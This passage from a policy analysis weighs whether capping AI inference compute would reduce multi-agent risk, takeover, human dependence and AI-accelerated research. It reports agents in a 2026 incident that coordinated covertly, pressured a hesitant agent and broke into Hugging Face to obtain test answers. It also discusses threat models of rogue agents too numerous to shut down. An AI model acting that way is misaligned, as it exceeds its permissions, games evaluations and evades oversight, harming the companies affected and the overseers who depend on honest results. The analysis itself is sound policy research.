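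The outcome became certain once the group reached a threshold size, which ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000 depending on the model and the words. Choosing a word is very different from sabotaging a company, and Flint and colleagues used models that are now old. But if more serious group effects have similar thresholds, a cap that cut the world's agents from 100 million to 10 million would still leave enough agents to form many groups above those thresholds.

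### The Hugging Face incident

The clearest real case of agents becoming more dangerous together is a July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that were supposed to work separately on cybersecurity tests used an internal software store as a message board. They shared discoveries, divided up the work and eventually broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for test answers. OpenAI says pooling their work and computing power gave them abilities well beyond what any one of them might have had alone.

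Agents influenced each other as well as sharing information. One agent recognized that attacking Hugging Face was outside its task and paused. Another then posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Earlier in the year, agents had also communicated through a largely dormant German programming wiki for about two months, according to Fortune (2026). SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers later found roughly 17,000 posts on the site, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade.

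More agents on the message board meant more discoveries to share, so the number of agents probably did make this incident worse. But the incident took place entirely within OpenAI's training and test runs, and a freeze on the world's chips would have left the company with ample capacity for those. OpenAI attributes the behavior mainly to other causes. The agents kept trying even when tasks looked impossible, and 93 percent of the tasks they discussed on the board during the incident came from a group of 198 that OpenAI's models had never solved. The agents mainly responsible also used an extremely large amount of reasoning effort, which a company could still allow under a cap by running fewer agents.

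### Takeover

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, argued in the 2022 essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that a large enough number of AI systems could defeat people without being smarter than them. Whoever built the first human-level system could use the computing power that had trained it to run several hundred million copies for about a year. If those copies worked together toward a goal that conflicted with human interests, they could be a match for humanity. Li and Bye's estimate that chips built through 2027 could run up to 171 million frontier agents suggests that populations approaching this size may soon be possible, though today's agents can't do everything a person can.

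According to this argument, rogue agents become much more dangerous once there are too many to shut down. A thousand could do serious damage, but people could probably still find them and shut them down. A hundred million might control so much of the economy and its computer systems that nobody could stop them. A cap on inference capacity would also limit what an AI system could do after escaping human control, since it could copy itself only onto existing chips.

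The copies would have to cooperate very well, and so far agents often don't. During the Hugging Face incident, one agent wrote on the message board that another agent's programs were blocking its work and that requests to pause had gone unanswered. But better models may cooperate better, and copies of a single model could share a harmful goal without having to persuade one another.

Nobody knows where the threshold lies, and it probably falls as agents become more capable, since each can do more. A cap would therefore have to keep the number of agents below a falling limit while efficiency gains pushed that number up. In the earlier example of a freeze on chips, each year of lost hardware growth delayed reaching any given number of agents by roughly 8 to 17 months. The delay would be valuable if governments used it to improve their control over AI, but otherwise the number of agents would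 still cross the threshold, only later.

### Could a few agents be enough?

The number of agents may hardly matter for some of the worst harms. One agent needs to succeed only once at stealing a powerful model's weights or helping someone make a dangerous pathogen. Success at such tasks depends mainly on how capable the agent is, so a limit on training more capable models would address these harms more directly.

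Even a very tight cap would leave plenty of agents for a small operation. Li and Bye's lowest estimate is 33 million frontier agents, and one percent of that is 330,000. With enough money, an attacker who needed a thousand agents could get them under any cap that anyone has seriously proposed.

Supporters can reply that a cap protects against more than the single worst agent. With fewer agents, people would do more of the work in companies and governments, where they could notice strange behavior, refuse orders and call for help. Many of the failures described above went unnoticed for a long time or happened because no agent took responsibility for checking. A person involved in the work might have caught some of them.

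The strength of this reply depends on which work people would do. If companies saved scarce agents for their most valuable work, people might take back routine tasks while agents kept the sensitive ones, where a failure does the most damage. More people at work would improve safety only if employers put them in jobs where they could monitor and stop the agents.

### Defenders need inference too

Defenders use AI to find and fix software flaws before attackers exploit them. These flaws have become more important. Verizon's 2026 study of more than 22,000 data breaches found that attackers got in through software flaws in 31 percent of cases and with stolen passwords in 13 percent, according to Clyde & Co.

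In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview model could find and exploit software flaws on its own, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since given defenders access to advanced models. In June, notable organizations published about 1,550 serious flaws, more than three times the monthly record before the announcement, according to Epoch AI (2026). Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 that month, but the figure can't show whether attacks have increased since then because it counts disclosed flaws, and software becomes safer when defenders find and fix them.

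Money, as well as better models, may explain part of the jump. According to jc-aiwiki (2026), a wiki that summarizes AI research, Anthropic's program for defenders included up to $100 million in credits for using its models. If those credits contributed to the jump, more inference led directly to more discovered flaws, and a shortage of inference capacity would slow the search for flaws.

Using AI to monitor other AI systems also takes inference. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes the company's service for reviewing agents' reasoning and actions, which can stop a conversation when it detects a possible problem. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI said it was putting significantly more computing power into monitoring its models' reasoning. In an interview quoted by the newsletter thezvi, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had shifted "a lot of compute" to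 alignment research and new monitoring systems.

A cap on inference capacity would affect the monitoring of AI agents and the search for software flaws differently. It would mean fewer agents to monitor as well as less capacity for monitoring them. But it would not reduce the amount of existing software or the number of flaws in it. Defenders would still have to search all the code that people rely on, while an attacker needs to find only one useful, unfixed flaw.

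Higher prices would also affect defenders unevenly. Banks and large software companies could pay more for inference, but hospitals and the volunteers who maintain widely used free software often couldn't. State-backed hackers could also afford the higher prices. A shortage would most likely reduce mass fraud but weaken protection against skilled attackers, unless governments or AI companies reserved cheap inference for the defenders who need it most.

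## Would scarcer inference keep society from depending on AI?

Supporters of a total compute cap worry that a shutdown will become harder to order as organizations rely more on AI. They hope scarce inference would limit the disruption a shutdown would cause.

Dependence here means how hard it would be to do without AI once skills, staff and procedures have adapted to it. Suppose an insurer employs 100 people to handle claims, and AI agents let it manage with 40. If the agents fail in the first month, the insurer can call back the 60 people who left. Three years later, those people have other jobs, the remaining 40 are out of practice, and nobody has updated the instructions for assessing a claim by hand. The insurer uses the same amount of AI as it did in the first month but depends on it far more.

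### Gradual disempowerment

The fullest account of why dependence could be dangerous comes from Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*. David Krueger is one of the co-authors. In their scenario, no AI system has to rebel. People hand over one job after another because AI does it better or more cheaply, until they have little influence left. The argument has six steps:

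1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep these institutions on their side deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also do it without trying, because the institutions can't function without human work and thought.
3. As AI replaces that work, people lose both kinds of influence.
4. Institutions already reward some things that harm people, and AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
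5. Trouble in one institution spreads to others. A company that grows rich from automation can use its money to change laws and public opinion.
6. If all these institutions drift away from human interests together, people may end up unable to command resources or affect decisions, and perhaps unable to meet their basic needs.

The argument depends most on the claim that institutions serve people partly because they need people's work. Wages make up about 60 percent of US economic output, and consumer spending about 70 percent, so businesses need people as workers and customers. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and a soldier can refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future government funded by AI profits to today's rentier states, which rely on income such as oil revenue. Those governments need less from their citizens and tend to give them less say. Sharing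 out the profits of AI would protect people's incomes, but people would then depend on a government that no longer needed their taxes or work.

Dependence on AI doesn't have to lead to permanent disempowerment. Modern countries can't do without electricity, but their governments still regulate power companies. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people lose both their influence and every realistic means of regaining it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while human influence erodes. Mass unemployment could instead lead to strikes, unrest or hostile laws that stop the process early.

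A cap on inference would affect the third step, the replacement of human work. If agents were scarce and expensive, employers would keep more people who could do the job unaided. Governments would still collect most of their taxes from workers, and fewer businesses would have a reason to fight restrictions on AI. Companies might also keep training beginners. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) describes how a company can look more efficient while it hires less, its staff spend more time checking AI output, and its long-term capability weakens.

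Expectations about AI could undo some of this. Kulveit and colleagues point out that people and companies stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace, well before AI can replace them. A student choosing a career in 2027 has to think about the jobs of 2035, so a cap that everyone expected to end in two years would do little to persuade that student to train as a claims assessor.

Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps, though they don't propose a compute cap. When a limit requires giving up more value, people gain more by evading it. A country that limits AI alone may also fall behind countries that don't, and the most powerful economies would then be in places where people have the least influence.

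### How much people depend on AI now

ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, over 100 million of them paying, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. It had 900 million in February 2026. In OpenAI's own study, individual users sent about 50 percent more messages a day six months after signing up than in their first month (Friar, 2026, *The Work Now Within Reach*).

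Half of US employees used AI in their jobs in February 2026, but only 13 percent used it every day, according to a Gallup survey of 23,717 employees reported in Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026). In July, Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos came closer to measuring dependence by asking workers whether AI had taken over work from other people. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) reports that 20 percent of the 1,106 workers surveyed said AI now handled at least one task that they or their team used to give to a coworker or contractor.

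AI usually did only part of a task, though. Among people whose work includes designing software, 10 percent had handed all or nearly all of that task to AI, and the share was below 7 percent for each of the nine other tasks in the survey. Workers kept 66 percent of AI outputs unchanged or with minor edits, which could mean the outputs were good or that workers weren't checking them closely.

OpenAI's own research staff use AI much more heavily. Friar reports that by mid-August, agents were doing 3.1 workdays of effort for every workday of human labor in that group.

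None of these figures shows what would happen if AI went away. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) identifies the same gap in most research on the subject and describes a study meant to address it, in which knowledge workers kept diaries during four days without language models. Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023 provided an earlier test. *Beyond Code* (2025) summarizes a study by Kreitmeir and Raschky, who found that losing access had no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of Italian programmers' output. The programmers resolved fewer of the bugs and requests on their lists, but the work of less experienced programmers improved. Suddenly losing AI therefore did little overall harm to these programmers in 2023, but ChatGPT was only months old then and couldn't work on a program for hours by itself, as today's agents can.

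### Evidence of lost skill

The best-known evidence that professionals lose skill after they start using AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced AI that marks suspicious growths on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared procedures done without AI in the three months before and the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 procedures before the change and in 22.4 percent of 648 procedures after it (reviewed in Zhou 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*).

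The comparison wasn't randomized, and the two groups of patients differed. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the differences they knew about and still found a decline, but they didn't report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find. The average number of adenomas per procedure didn't fall significantly, and the number of advanced ones hardly changed. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) argues that these results are hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence that doctors lose skill this way.

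A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after a period of AI use. The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters in 28.3 percent of procedures before they had AI and 27.2 percent after it was removed, a difference that chance could easily explain. The less experienced doctors found more with AI than before, and showed no significant change after it was removed. By then, however, they had also gained more than a year of practice, which could have hidden some loss of skill.

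Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when Budzyń and colleagues measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using AI. That would reassure anyone who wants to keep a shutdown possible, at least where people learned the skill before AI arrived.

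Beginners may be at more risk because they have fewer skills to recover. *Brainrot* (2026) describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin with 52 novice programmers. Those who had AI help were worse at understanding, reading and debugging code, and they weren't significantly faster.

Even a few minutes of AI help can make people perform worse once it is removed. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave people fraction problems and let a randomly chosen group consult GPT-5, then took it away without warning for the last three problems. The AI group solved 57 percent of those, compared with 74 percent for the others. That gap probably exaggerates the effect, because weak students in the AI group could pass the screening by copying answers. In a second experiment with a fairer screening test, the AI group solved 71 percent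 and the others 77 percent.

How people used the AI seemed to matter a lot. Those who mainly asked for answers solved 65 percent of the final problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76 percent. People chose how to use it, so the gap may partly reflect how the two groups already differed. The experiments lasted about 15 minutes and participants weren't paid for correct answers, so the results can't show how years of use at work would affect people.

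Only one of these experiments varied the cost of help, which a cap would change. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solving logic puzzles asked for AI help more often when requests cost less, and those who asked did worse after the help ended. This supports the idea that scarcity protects skill, if a cap makes the relevant kind of help more expensive.

### What a cap would leave alone

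Much of the help in these studies takes very little computing power. If each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users received ten 500-token replies every day, they would together need about 70 million tokens per second. Epoch AI estimated that the world's GB200 and GB300 chips could produce 20 billion tokens per second when running an open model on short requests. Everyday chat would take up about 0.35 percent of that, or 3.5 percent if hidden reasoning made each reply ten times as long. A larger model would need more computing power, but ordinary chat would still be among the least demanding uses of AI.

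Agents use far more computation per user than chat does, but they have far fewer users. A programmer whose agents write a million tokens a day uses as much output as 200 of those chat users, and the agents' long contexts require further computation. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users of ChatGPT and just over 2 million of Codex, its coding agent. The polyp detectors in the colonoscopy studies are small specialized systems that work with a clinic's own equipment, so a freeze on data centers would hardly affect them.

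A cap would therefore do little about students who copy answers, people who take their news from a chatbot, or doctors who stop looking carefully. It would mainly restrict agents that take over whole jobs. That could still help prevent gradual disempowerment, because governments and businesses stop needing people only when AI replaces a large amount of work. But light use of AI can also weaken human influence. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with independent agents. If those teams do well while their human members defer to the AI, important work could drift away from human values even though people still hold the jobs.

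A shortage also removes the least valuable uses first, so it reduces dependence by less than it reduces inference. Suppose four uses of AI need equal computing power and are worth $100 billion, $50 billion, $20 billion and $10 billion a year. Halving the supply would eliminate the last two if the remaining capacity went to the highest bidders. A later shutdown would then cost $150 billion a year instead of $180 billion, a reduction of 17 percent.

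There may be easier ways to preserve human skill than limiting inference. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which people learn only through practice and forget what they don't use. In the model, human skill holds up as AI improves, then collapses once AI passes a critical level of capability, and is hard to rebuild. Requiring people to do 20 percent of their tasks without AI preserves most of that skill. These results follow from the model's assumptions, not from measurements. If they are roughly right, a practice requirement would work even with unlimited chips, while limiting the quantity of AI would leave the main danger in place, because capability could still pass the critical level.

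### The risk of a sudden jump

Opponents of a cap worry that it could leave society less prepared for AI. If models kept improving while few people could use them, the gap between what AI could do and what society was used to would widen every year. When the limit ended, the new abilities would arrive all at once. This is often called an overhang.

People seem to learn about new technology partly by living with it. Kulveit and colleagues describe how societies slowly developed cultural "antibodies" to spam, online radicalization and social media addiction. A country that had barely used capable agents might have no customs for when to trust them, few court rulings on who is liable for their mistakes, and few managers who had seen them fail.

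The size of the jump would depend on the kind of limit. If a government restricted only inference, developers could keep buying chips for training, then switch them to running agents on the day the restriction ended. After a construction freeze, companies would have no such reserve and would need time to build data centers, although they could quickly put better chips into existing buildings. A freeze would also restrict training somewhat, so new models might improve less while it lasted.

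Even so, a long freeze could leave a lot of growth to catch up on once it ended. If agent capacity would otherwise have grown 4.6-fold a year, two years without any hardware growth would leave it at about 1/21 of what it would have been, regardless of how much software contributed. Chip factories couldn't make up that difference in a few months unless manufacturers had stockpiled chips or sold them to countries without a freeze.

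A cap might also keep the most advanced systems inside the companies that build them. OpenAI already uses unreleased models for its own work, and Friar reports that one of them solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open problem in fluid mathematics. If chips were scarce, a developer might keep such a model for itself and sell customers a smaller one. Legislators, judges and the public would then know less about what AI could do, while the developer's staff grew used to working with the more advanced model.

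### Who would get the scarce agents

Access is unequal even without a cap. NationofChange's *Two-thirds of US workers expect AI to make their jobs worse* (2026) describes a June Ipsos survey in which AI use at work was concentrated among college graduates and people earning at least $100,000. More than a billion people use ChatGPT for free. If inference became expensive, OpenAI could earn more by selling the computing time they use to businesses, although advertising might pay for some free use.

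Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* argues from the left that a moratorium on data centers would be a strategic mistake that would probably worsen the concentration of wealth its supporters want to prevent. Existing data centers would become more valuable because nobody could build competing ones, and their owners could decide who got to use them.

Concentrated access could also give a few people power over everyone else. A government could become less answerable to its citizens without automating its whole economy, by starting with surveillance, policing and the army. It could probably outbid almost anyone for the AI agents to do this. A cap on inference could therefore protect ordinary jobs while AI replaced the officials and soldiers who can now refuse orders.

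On the other hand, that government would still need most people to work and pay taxes. Strikes would still hurt it, and it couldn't yet live on AI profits the way some governments live on oil. A cap with public rules for sharing capacity would also be much safer than one that let capacity go to the highest bidder.

### Time or exposure

Supporters of a cap can answer that institutions need time more than they need exposure to AI. Over a billion people already use AI every week, so a cap wouldn't leave society ignorant of it. Regulators, courts and universities could study the newest agents in a few thousand trials, which even a tight cap would allow if developers gave them access. But these institutions lack the time to act on what they learn, since training a doctor takes about a decade, and writing a law and testing it in court can take years.

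This reply is convincing for problems that show up in small trials, such as an agent that deletes files or a doctor who stops looking carefully. It's weaker for problems that appear only when AI use is widespread, such as falling tax revenue or whole professions that stop recruiting. Trials can't fully reproduce those problems, but a society can watch for them in industries that adopt agents early, such as software.

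Governments would also have to use the time a freeze gave them, for instance by writing liability rules, protecting training places and practicing for a shutdown. If they had no plan for ending the freeze, capacity could jump suddenly. Releasing new capacity in yearly steps would avoid most of that risk.

Better measurements could settle part of the disagreement. Since October, Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) has surveyed Americans every month with the same questions about AI, which will show how quickly use is growing but not how much harm a shutdown would do. To measure that, hospitals, banks and government offices could work without AI for one day every few months and record what went wrong. If each test went worse than the one before, dependence would be growing and a delay would be more valuable. If people managed about as well each time, as Italy's programmers did in 2023, there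 would be little dependence for a cap to prevent. Longer versions of the Norwegian trial, with people who had trained with AI from the start, could show whether lost skills return within weeks or have to be taught again.

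## Would scarcer inference slow AI research done by AI?

AI companies use agents to help build their next models. Better agents speed up research, and faster research produces better agents. A training cap doesn't restrict most of this loop, so slowing the loop could be the largest added benefit of a total compute cap.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), an economic model of AI research, separates two ways that better algorithms speed up further research. They let the same chips do more research work, and they let agents take on tasks that previously only people could do. Suppose a project takes people 100 days, and agents can do 90 days' worth of it almost instantly. The project then takes 10 days, however many agents the company adds. If a better model can do 95 days' worth, the project takes 5 days on the same chips. A cap on inference capacity directly limits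 how many agents a company can run, but it limits what each agent can do only by slowing the research that improves agents.

### How far the loop has gone

The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

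The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one scale. Since October 2025, scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' capabilities, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

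METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

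OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's median researcher used more than $600 of model output a day by mid-August, at the prices customers pay, and that the 90th percentile was above $7,000. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) read earlier values off the company's chart and put the median at about $50 a day in April and $150 in June. On these figures, the median roughly quadrupled between June and mid-August.

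Spending more on agents doesn't necessarily speed up research proportionally. OpenAI reports that its researchers are writing more code and running more experiments, but it doesn't expect overall progress to grow as fast. People still choose the research priorities and judge the results. Over the last six months, more than half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

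The AI Futures Project has shortened its forecasts twice this year. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An Automated Coder is an AI system good enough that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. After METR's assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They calculate that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold speedup from AI alone. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speedup that large by November at less than 4 percent.

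### Agents and experiments

Research needs both labor and experiments. Researchers, human or AI, come up with ideas and write the code to test them, and the experiments show which ideas work. Economists describe such a combination with a production function:

> R = [aL^r + (1 − a)K^r]^(1/r)

Here R is the rate of research progress, L is AI labor and K is computing power for experiments. The number a, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of labor, and r sets how easily one input can replace the other. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − r), so r = −1 gives an elasticity of 0.5 and r = 0.5 gives an elasticity of 2. The inputs are complements if the elasticity is below 1, so extra agents achieve little without extra experiments. If it is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and agents can largely make up for missing experiments, perhaps by predicting results or designing better tests.

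Suppose L and K both start at 1, with a = 0.5, so that R is also 1. Agents then increase labor tenfold while experiments stay the same, giving L = 10 and K = 1. With an elasticity of 0.5:

> R = 1 / (0.5/10 + 0.5/1) = 1 / 0.55 ≈ 1.82

Halving L to 5 gives 1/0.6, or about 1.67, which is a loss of 8 percent. With an elasticity of 2:

> R = (0.5 × √10 + 0.5 × √1)² ≈ 4.33

Halving L now gives 2.62, a loss of 40 percent. The table also includes the middle case, an elasticity of 1, where the formula becomes L^a × K^(1−a).

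| Elasticity | Progress when L = 10 and K = 1 | Loss from halving labor | Loss from halving experiments | Loss from halving both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 8% | 48% | 50% |
| 1 | 3.16 | 29% | 29% | 50% |
| 2 | 4.33 | 40% | 14% | 50% |

The effect of limiting inference alone therefore depends heavily on the elasticity. A total compute cap that shrinks both inputs by half slows research by half in every row. (The formula leaves out human researchers, who would keep working under a cap, so the real loss would be somewhat smaller.)

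A developer could also reduce the effect of a limit on inference by using the idle chips for experiments. OpenAI made a similar shift in August, when new security rules restricted work on its Astra model. The computing power used for training and experiments with Astra-class models fell by 59 percent in a week, but OpenAI reports that increased work on other models offset about 85 percent of the drop.

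The same example can show how much this would help. A developer that wanted the fastest progress would move chips between agents and experiments until moving more would not speed it up. Each input's share of the research chips would then equal its share of the sum inside the formula's brackets. The agents' share would be 9 percent (0.05 out of 0.55) when the elasticity is 0.5 and 76 percent when it is 2.

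If a rule halves the number of agents but the developer moves the freed chips to experiments, the loss falls from 8 percent to about 5 percent at an elasticity of 0.5, and from 40 percent to about 15 percent at an elasticity of 2. Limiting inference alone would then have fairly little effect in both cases, whereas a cap on total compute would leave no idle chips to move.

### The dispute over the elasticity

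Nobody has a good measurement of the elasticity of substitution between computing power and labor in AI research. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made what they call the first empirical estimate for frontier AI research, and their two models gave opposite results. Computing power and labor are strong substitutes in the baseline model, but strong complements, with an elasticity close to zero, in the model that accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments.

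Suppose a company gets ten times as many chips, but its AI models have grown so much that a useful experiment needs ten times as much computing power. The company's research compute has grown tenfold by the first model's measure, but it hasn't grown by the second's, because the company can run only as many useful experiments as before.

The right measure depends on whether small experiments can show what will work in a large model. If they usually can, agents could design many small tests and make good use of a fixed stock of chips. If many ideas fail only at full size, a company has to run large tests, however clever its agents are. The data don't show which is the case, and Whitfill and Wu also had trouble measuring research compute and wages. They plan randomized trials to get a better estimate.

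The elasticity also determines whether the loop could keep speeding up on a frozen stock of chips. In the example, with an elasticity of 0.5, R never rises above 2, however many agents the company adds. Raising L from 10 to 100 lifts R only from 1.82 to 1.98. At an elasticity of 1, the same increase lifts R from 3.16 to 10, and at an elasticity of 2, from 4.33 to 30.

This matters for a total compute cap because better software would keep increasing the number of agents that a fixed stock of chips can run. Halving the chips at any given moment has the same proportional effect in every row of the table. But over several years, a freeze could hold research near a ceiling if the elasticity is low, while research could keep accelerating if it is high. Better software would probably also reduce the compute that each experiment needs, which would raise the ceiling.

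Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, has a simple model of the faster case. Lifland and colleagues report that it predicts superintelligence in around a year if there is a "software-only singularity", in which AI progress accelerates by itself without more chips. Whether that would happen is disputed. It probably won't if the elasticity is low and experiments don't come to need much less compute.

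The acceleration at Anthropic provides some evidence, but it fits more than one elasticity. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backward from a doubling of overall progress to how much AI must have sped up researchers' labor:

1. Progress comes from better algorithms as well as larger training runs. If training runs grow only at their usual rate, algorithms have to improve about two to three times as fast as before for overall progress to double.
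2. Better algorithms take both labor and experiments. If the two matter equally and the elasticity is 1, a speedup in labor has to be the square of the speedup in algorithms, which gives 4 to 9 times.
3. Researchers find the easiest improvements first, so keeping up the faster pace takes more and more labor. This raises the figure to perhaps 10 times.

Anthropic's staff report a speedup of about 12 times from their internal models, close to Cotra's result, but such reports can be far too high. An earlier survey suggested that a model had made the staff four times as productive, but Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimated the real speedup in labor at about 1.55 times.

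Even a true tenfold speedup wouldn't tell us the elasticity. In the example, it gives 1.82 times the progress at an elasticity of 0.5, which is also close to METR's estimate. The two explanations differ mainly in their predictions. With the lower elasticity, another tenfold gain in labor would add almost nothing, and Anthropic's pace should level off soon unless it gets more research compute. METR found no obvious bottleneck, which is evidence against such a low limit on progress, but its supporting analysis isn't public. OpenAI says computing power already limits its progress and may limit it more as other obstacles shrink.

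Growth in research compute may also explain some of the acceleration that METR attributes to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that when agents make researchers more productive, a company has a strong reason to give them more compute for experiments. Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. If labor and compute both double, progress doubles, and compute accounts for 45 percent of the gain on a logarithmic scale. METR attributes 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. Splitting that share in the same proportions would leave AI labor with 44 percent of the acceleration, and Tadepalli also puts AI's share below half.

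This doesn't contradict METR's finding about training compute, because a company can expand its experiments without making its training runs grow faster. But the argument depends on Anthropic's incentives, and the company hasn't published how much its research compute grew. If Tadepalli is right, a training cap would have left much of the acceleration in place, while a total compute cap would have removed a good part of it. Tadepalli concludes that a limit on research compute alone could do the same without restricting customers.

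### Limits to parallel work

Adding agents also brings diminishing returns, because agents working at the same time may test the same idea or wait for each other's results. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models this effect with a "stepping-on-toes" parameter, λ. Progress is proportional to R^λ, where R is now the total research effort. Doubling the effort doubles progress if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41 percent if λ is 0.5.

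Duplicated work also reduces a cap's effect, because the first agents a company gives up are often the ones that add least. With λ at 0.5, halving both research inputs would slow progress by 29 percent instead of 50 percent. The economic model doesn't establish the true value of λ, so 50 percent is best treated as the upper end of the slowdown from a cap that halves both inputs.

A tenfold speedup of every researcher is also worth more than ten times as many researchers. Cotra compares the speedup to living through ten days for each day that passes outside, and doubts that hiring any number of people could have accelerated Anthropic as much. Extra workers often can't start until someone else has finished a step, which faster workers would finish sooner. Agents have similar difficulties, and in the shared-budget experiment by Paliskara and colleagues, most agents in the largest teams did nothing.

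A company short of chips might therefore prefer a few fast agents to many slow ones, even though its chips would then produce less in total. A cap would make that lost output matter more. But if research depends mainly on a few agents working quickly through a chain of steps, the company could give up most of its slower agents before progress slowed much.

Human judgment also limits how fast AI can do research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models research with separate inputs for human labor, experiments and inference. If inference grows much faster than the number of human researchers, and people still have to do part of the work, extra inference becomes less valuable. A team that can check the work of only 20 agents gains little from running 200, so a cap that reduced the number to 100 would barely slow it. As agents learn to check their own work, human checking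 stops being a limit, so a cap would slow research more and unrestricted inference could speed it up more.

### How much computing power research agents use

Sceptics object that research agents need only a small share of a developer's chips, and that the developer would cut almost any other use of them first. AI 2027's compute forecast, published in 2025, assumed that a leading company would run its research agents on 6 percent of its computing power. Companies' actual shares have since become easier to estimate, though OpenAI doesn't publish its own.

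In OpenAI's figures, median spending is $600 a day and the 90th percentile is $7,000. The average is well above the median because a small group of heavy users accounts for much of the spending. If spending follows a log-normal distribution, the average is nearly $4,000. At that rate, if OpenAI had 1,000 researchers (a number invented for illustration), they would use roughly $4 million worth of output a day.

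Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour each, they would cost $82 million a day, and research agents would account for about 5 percent of that. With 2,000 researchers, the share would be about 10 percent. The true share could be lower, because OpenAI has probably added chips since then and customer prices include profit. It could also be higher, because the spending figures leave out some usage.

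The estimate is close to the 2025 forecast, but the share may not stay small. The median researcher's spending quadrupled between June and late August, and median token use in the research department had grown 56-fold between November 2025 and June 2026, according to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*. If spending quadrupled again on the same chips, a 5 percent share would become 20 percent.

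Experiments and training probably use far more compute than AI agents do. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies disclose how they use their chips, and gives an example in which 64 percent of compute goes to research that improves capabilities and 19 percent to customers. The numbers are illustrative, and the 64 percent includes both coding agents and the attempts that models generate during reinforcement learning. If agents used 6 of those 64 points, they would account for about 9 percent of the compute for capabilities research.

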